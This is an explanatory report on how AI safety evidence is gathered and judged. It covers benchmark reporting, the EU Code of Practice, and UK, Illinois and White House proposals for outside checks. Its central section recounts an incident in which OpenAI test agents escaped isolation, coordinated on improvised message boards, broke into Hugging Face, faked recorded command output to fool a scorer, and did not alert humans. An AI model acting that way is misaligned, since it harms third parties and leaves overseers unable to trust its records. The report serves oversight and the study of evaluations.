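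Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of all the pairs, so readers cannot compare those results with anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) differed by more than 5%. That figure could mislead if quoted alone, because it covers a tiny part of the collection. By another count in the same paper, only 7.2% of the pairs reported by more than one party differed that much.

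Developers were the only source on safety benchmarks in 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents. The low safety figure offers limited reassurance because the collection draws mainly on public leaderboards and shared testing software, so it probably includes few of the private tests companies run for weapons risks.

*Evaluation Cards* allows that a setting may be missing because it wasn't captured, whereas the EvalEval Coalition's guide for officials, *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, treats an undisclosed detail as a claim the tester intentionally didn't make. The first reading is fairer, and an official should check the original report before accusing a company of hiding anything.

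The guide also warns that the tool doesn't certify any model as safe or replace an audit. According to the paper, the completeness signal measures "adequacy not rigor". FrontierMath illustrates the difference. Epoch AI published its instructions to models, its token limits and a dated list of changes, but the benchmark still had errors in 42% of its problems for more than a year.

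## The Hugging Face incident: a company's account and outside investigations

Outsiders investigating an accident inside a company depend on the records the company kept and agrees to share, because they can't rerun the accident the way they could run o3 to check OpenAI's FrontierMath score.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, working for hours or days with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

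### Two reports from one company's records

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it wrote with the safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood Research also posted the report on its own site, so readers could easily count the two investigations as three.

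| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July on |
| Evidence | Its own logs, training records and security alerts | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work |
| Main supplier of the evidence | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Control before publication | OpenAI's own | OpenAI could remove non-public information and comment on drafts |
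| Agents in the attack | No count | About 700 of the roughly 1,200 that used the message board |
| Agents' main aim | To find the test's solutions | To learn how the test was scored |
| Tampering with records | No effect on the logs that graders and monitors see | Faked output in at least 96 transcripts |

The figures of 1,200 and 700 come only from the outside investigators, who had an AI model classify the transcripts. The 700 agents were more than half of those on the message board but less than 4% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

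Both reports say that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage. Both also cite impossible tasks as a cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from those 198.

This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, its researchers explained them, and it read several drafts of the outside report. It also used the outside investigators' work in its own analysis, as it had announced in July (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

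Hugging Face provides better corroboration because it could examine its own systems. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes Hugging Face's report as shorter than OpenAI's but more technical, with evidence from Hugging Face's systems. The break-in is therefore much better established than the GTG-1002 campaign, for which no victim appears to have published an account.

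### Why the agents attacked

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the solutions. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July, when it covered Hugging Face's report.

METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers more than two days before the attack, but believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained the wrong way. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers, so they could have passed without the attack.

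OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, falls between the two explanations. It calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but also says that many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer.

Both explanations may be true of different agents, since some did download private files from related tests. But the investigators' explanation is more troubling for anyone who relies on AI evaluations, because stealing answers inflates an agent's score on one test, while learning to fake the record of its work could undermine any test graded from such records. An assessor who read only OpenAI's technical report could easily miss this risk.

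### Whether the agents altered the evidence

The two reports are hardest to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR and Redwood Research found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had replaced or added to the recorded output of a command. All of these cases were small, obvious tests.

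Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. But the investigators thought that if there had been a scorer, it would have read transcripts like the ones they had. OpenAI had reviewed the investigators' drafts, so it was better placed to explain the discrepancy, but it didn't do so in its report.

The answer matters because both reports rely on these records. For example, both found little sign that agents tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, which is reassuring only if the transcripts are reliable. The investigators could not rule out tampering that left no trace, though they would have expected to see some intermediate cases if agents had got that far.

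### What more access changed

The outside team consisted of two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

The outside investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more during their first visit. On the second visit, they took 15 messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three of the agents. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

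OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. This time they could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, so the true share is probably between 95% and nearly 100%. It was only from this larger set that they learned agents had successfully faked some of their output. A report published after the first visit would have been honest but would have missed one of the investigation's most important findings.

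Checking a sample like this is a good way to find out whether a company has shared enough. But the investigators were comparing one OpenAI dataset with another, so they would not have noticed anything missing from both.

Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it gave the agents, but METR and Redwood Research report that these instructions clearly told agents to use only a specified flaw in the target software. This makes it harder to attribute the attack to a misunderstanding. METR and Redwood Research also found that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

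### What the outsiders could not check

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, which covered seven agreed questions. One, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question is fair, but the answer also shifts some attention from OpenAI to the people who wrote the test.

The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. According to The Decoder, METR said a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

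Several of OpenAI's more reassuring claims therefore remain unchecked. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says, based on preliminary experiments, that the software and instructions used in its products can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. Both claims may be true, but they come from a company that wants to resume testing and sell its models. OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario", although its timeline shows agents using improvised message boards in May and June.

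OpenAI's admissions deserve more trust. OpenAI reported that on 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to agents taking ExploitGym, and that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. They are the most damaging part of the story for OpenAI's management, and readers know about them from OpenAI because the outside investigators had agreed not to judge the company's response.

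Many of the transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, a problem that more goodwill from OpenAI wouldn't have solved. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents look more honest or better coordinated than they were. They noticed no deliberate deception, but weren't confident they would have caught it. They also ran 12 searches through the full set of transcripts, but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them.

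### How the terms of an evaluation affect the result

The same pressures affect routine tests of new models, which usually involve less time and less disclosure. Several evaluators describe these pressures in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time available. A finding of "no serious problems" is weaker evidence after four days of testing than after 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

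Access affects what evaluators can find out even when they have plenty of time. The Hugging Face investigators could read the agents' private reasoning, which they needed to establish a motive. But they couldn't run new experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers.

METR took no fee from OpenAI for the analysis, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that such access and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations with AI companies "cordial". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

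Confidentiality limits what readers can check. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but disclosing removals is far better than making them silently.

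OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators are this candid, but readers still can't see the report's earlier wording.

If a company can block publication, the evidence may be biased even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find serious problems in 30, and companies block 15 of those 30 reports. Readers would see 85 reports, of which 15 (18%) describe serious problems, although the evaluators found such problems in 30% of the models.

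### What a report should disclose

*Audit Cards* proposes six features that every evaluation report should cover. It scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each feature, from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The last column of the table applies the same features to the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

| Feature | What to disclose | Average score | In METR and Redwood Research's report |
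|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 | Names and employers |
| What | The scope and purpose of the evaluation | 1.25 | Seven questions, the dates and a list of exclusions |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the results | 1.15 | The methods, including the reliance on AI |
| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 | Six days on site, the data supplied and the lack of access to the main model |
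| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits |
| Review | Any independent review, and how to get errors corrected | 1.10 | OpenAI's comments and its right to redact |

The two lowest scores are for the features from which readers could learn the most about a company's influence. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes). All seven scored zero on integrity, and only reports written by developers scored any points.

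These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. An evaluator could get full marks by disclosing that it had two days, no access to the model's reasoning and a contract that let the developer veto the results. The disclosure would still help readers, who would know to give the results little weight. Review is the feature that needs the most care, because comments from the company under investigation can correct mistakes but aren't an independent check.

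### Whether companies act on outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard University's Belfer Center, looked at what happens after evaluation reports are published. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this study and *Audit Cards*. The study collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

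Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that described what might be a credible safety hazard by developers' own published standards. The researchers judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

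The 86% figure is better read as the share of serious warnings that drew no response outsiders could verify than as the share that companies ignored. The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said that it was responding to the outside finding. If a developer quietly fixed a flaw, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, the study would count that as no response.

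Unless a developer says what it did about an outside finding, a risk assessor who cites that finding a year later can't tell whether it still applies to the product on sale. Casper and his colleagues suggest formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and financial industries.

### Embedded evaluators

The Hugging Face case is a good argument for evaluators working closely with developers, even though some might avoid these conflicts by taking no favours and testing only publicly available models. People outside OpenAI could see the break-in, but only someone with access to the agents' reasoning could find that most of the effort had gone into fooling a scorer. The investigators' findings also improved each time OpenAI gave them more data. Without those records, an independent team would probably have kept repeating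 the simpler story about stolen answers.

Close access can also yield reassuring evidence that would be hard to get otherwise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't game their tasks to serve some goal far beyond them. He also said it is very difficult to make sure that test results are informative about other settings.

A company could give evaluators full access without keeping broad control over what they publish. It could limit its redactions to security risks and genuine trade secrets, and let an outside referee settle disputes. The company would lose some control over its reputation, which is presumably why companies have been slow to offer this.

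In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic has gone further so far, announcing a partnership in the middle of the month with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to have access similar to that of employees. NPR calls this the first arrangement of its kind in the field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar one. The plans are only a few weeks old, and no findings from an embedded evaluator at either company seem to be public yet.

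Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. It therefore has a commercial reason to want those tools to look safe, and has more to lose from a bad report than METR, which receives free credits. Separate teams might reduce this conflict of interest, but according to NPR, neither company's press release acknowledged it. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

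## Legal rules on evidence: the EU Code of Practice and demands for outside checks

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. In the European Union, the AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to produce evidence. They must test these models, assess and reduce their "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms that the most advanced models make possible), and report serious incidents.

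The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025. Marta Ziosi and Anka Reuel also helped lead the drafting, so the Code doesn't independently confirm what they and Bengio argue elsewhere.

Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, although following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that they do. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

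### Evidence beyond model tests

A signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of a model. For each, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Model tests are only part of the basis for that estimate.

The developer must also gather "model-independent information", meaning data and research that aren't tied to one model. The Code's examples include literature reviews, comparisons with rival models, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or the public. After release, the developer must keep collecting evidence from sources such as user feedback, online forums and known malware.

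However, Samwald and colleagues set a detailed quality standard only for model tests. A developer reviewing the cybercrime literature in summer 2025 could have cited the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks and still met this requirement. The developer also doesn't have to record who funded the studies it cites.

### The standard for tests

Tests must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts.

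| Requirement | Meaning | Some ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the conditions of the test | Large enough samples, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test | Documenting how the test differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Outside replication, peer review, or giving the data and code to the regulator |

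Anthropic's 2025 trial of written weapons plans would have struggled to meet the first requirement, because its groups were so small.

Testers must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", so a developer worried about skilled hackers can't test its model with one attempt and no tools. They must use methods that reduce the chance of a model deliberately underperforming. If the case for release depends on safeguards, the developer has to test whether people can bypass them.

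The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most tests. SecureBio had only four days with Astra.

### When outsiders must test a model

In addition to running its own tests, a developer must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. The developer is exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It is also exempt if it looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any, but it must then treat the missing tests as a source of extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

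The developer chooses the evaluator and has to explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. In the first draft of the Code, quoted by The Decoder, the AI Office was one of the possible testers.

An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Samwald and colleagues don't say whether a fee creates financial dependence. A large firm that gets 1% of its income from a developer probably isn't dependent on it, but a small non-profit that gets most of its income from the same fee probably is.

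Evaluators get better terms after a model's release. The developer must give enough of them free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. That limit would stop a company from suppressing a bad result, but it doesn't apply to tests before release, when the findings matter most.

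### A new model that is "as safe as" the old one

Suppose a developer released Model A after a full assessment and now wants to release Model B, a faster and cheaper version, without new outside tests. The developer first has to show that A is a valid reference. A qualifies if the assessment found its risks acceptable, the AI Office has received the report, there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable, and the developer knows A well. The Code assumes that a company meets this last condition for its own models.

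For B, the developer needs three kinds of evidence:

- It can't reasonably foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario" for B.
- B scores no higher than A on relevant benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error".
- No known difference in B's design, abilities, tools or safeguards could materially increase the risk.

The developer makes this case separately for each risk. With these invented scores, it has a better case on biology than on hacking.

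| Test | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 300 | 61% | 60% |
| Hacking | 100 | 40% | 46% |

The six-point increase on the hacking test could be chance, since by a rough calculation the 95% margin on the difference is about 14 points either way. On a test with 1,000 questions, the margin would be about four points and the increase would be clear. If developers could use this uncertainty to dismiss an increase, the smallest tests would make it easiest to call a more dangerous model equally safe. The word "negligible" should rule this out, and the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error.

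The biology result isn't conclusive either, because its margin of error is about eight points, so B could be several points better than A. Even equal scores wouldn't be enough if B could operate laboratory equipment and A couldn't.

The developer would therefore need outside tests of B for hacking. It could skip them for biology if it convinced the AI Office that its safety margin was wide enough. If B qualified on every risk, the developer wouldn't have to publish even a summary of its report.

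This exception avoids pointless repetition, but it relies heavily on the assessment of A. If A loses its status as a safe reference, perhaps after an accident, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped. The Code also doesn't seem to stop B from becoming the reference for Model C, and C for Model D. If each model scored two points higher than the last and the developer called every increase minor, five releases would add ten points without a new outside test. The AI Office would have to notice the pattern in the reports.

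### What the AI Office receives

A developer must send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the day of release. Several of the items required in the report address weaknesses in companies' published system cards.

| Weakness in published evidence | Required in the Model Report |
|---|---|
| Companies don't explain why their results show safety | A "detailed justification" for accepting the risk, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
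| Companies test only with safeguards or only without them | A comparison of the risk in both cases |
| Readers can't tell how hard the testers tried | How the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities |
| Companies leave out unwelcome tests | "All results" relevant to understanding the risks |
| Readers see scores but not the model's work | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test |
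| Outside testers' access is unclear | The access and resources they had, and any available reports by them |

Five samples are too few to reliably find an occasional problem. If 7% of transcripts were faulty, the rate of tampering in the Hugging Face case, five random samples would include no faulty ones about 70% of the time. The AI Office would need 42 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more than five, so this safeguard depends on whether its staff ask. The developer also decides which results are "relevant", and the Code doesn't require developers to register their tests in advance.

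Developers give the AI Office the full report, with only the redactions that national security laws require. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The Code doesn't require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends its reasons for going ahead with the release.

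### What the Commission has done so far

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher amount applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

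The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety from more than 30 companies, but this report may combine details from the two sets.

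These requests don't show that any company broke the rules. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, so the replies are probably more trustworthy than companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. If a reply is inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself.

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on developers' statements. No fine or recall of a general-purpose model under these powers appears to be public yet.

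The AI Office also collects evidence from people outside a company's management. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for insiders and another for businesses that build on a developer's model. The general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model developers, so an outside researcher who finds a flaw in a safety assessment can't use it to report the developer.

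### Britain: a proposed regulator

Britain has no law on the safety of leading AI models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in this arrangement, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of safety evidence before release. It warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

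*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the committee first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of four developers, and then heard from AISI and officials. This order was useful because the companies had to answer specific criticisms in public, which a system card doesn't require them to do.

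A House of Commons select committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification and could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. High-risk systems would also need an independently reviewed safety assessment before deployment. In its summary, the committee doesn't say who would choose or pay the verifiers.

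Prime Minister Andy Burnham has accepted part of this. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and he offers companies AISI's help with evaluations, which they can refuse.

### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois has gone further than other US states. From 1 January 2028, its law SB 315 will require each large developer of leading models to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the audit's result, and neither may have any other financial interest in the other, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

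The law firms DLA Piper (2026) and Skadden differ on what the audit covers. DLA Piper reads it as covering the section on developers' safety frameworks, while Skadden describes an audit of all the law's obligations and the developer's internal controls. On either reading, the auditor mainly checks compliance. Akerman, another law firm, notes that the law doesn't on its face let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. A developer that promised very little testing and kept its promise might therefore pass.

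The auditor's report must describe any non-compliance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Latham & Watkins. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get only a redacted copy, whereas the EU's AI Office gets the developer's own report nearly in full. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

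### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company presumably selects and pays its own auditor, and it has no legal duty to act on the auditor's findings.

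| | EU Code | UK committee's proposal | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | Left open in the summary | The developer | Presumably the company |
| Who pays | The developer supplies the resources | Left open in the summary | The developer | Presumably the company |
| Who sees the evidence | The AI Office nearly in full, the public in summary | Presumably the new regulator | The auditor what it needs, the state and public a redacted report | No legal duty to show anyone |
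| What happens if the evaluator disagrees | The developer explains its decision, and the Commission can intervene | The regulator could delay or prohibit deployment | The report records non-compliance, and the attorney general can seek penalties | No legal consequence |

The EU and Illinois both let the developer choose who checks it. In the EU, an evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, and the Commission can then restrict the model. An auditor in Illinois with the same worry might have no violation to report if the developer kept to its own framework.

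### Cost, secrecy and too few evaluators

Twenty business days of testing can delay a release by about four weeks while a rival goes ahead. The EU's exception for similar models reduces this delay, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help. The UK committee argues that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. The prospect of those sales gives Britain a commercial interest in other countries requiring outside checks.

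Secrecy is harder to deal with. Besides the risk of theft, detailed results on weapons could help attackers. Restricting the full report to a regulator is a reasonable compromise, but the public then has to trust the regulator's judgment. Companies may also look less hard for problems if they have to report what they find, as BSA argued in the American consultation.

An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed a response to that last objection, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Under the proposal, regulators couldn't penalise a company on the basis of information it had to report about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. This would probably make companies more candid but some violations harder to punish. The committee also wants embedded evaluators with "employee-like access".

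The shortage of qualified evaluators could weaken the EU Code most, because a developer that can't find one may release its model without outside tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would also make them less dependent on the companies they test. California has passed laws to create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Experts advising California's governor now recommend making independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment.

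Governments could do more of the testing themselves, but some have little money for it. The American government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The centre's whole budget would pay for about five trials like the one that tested novices in a laboratory, leaving almost nothing for other risks.
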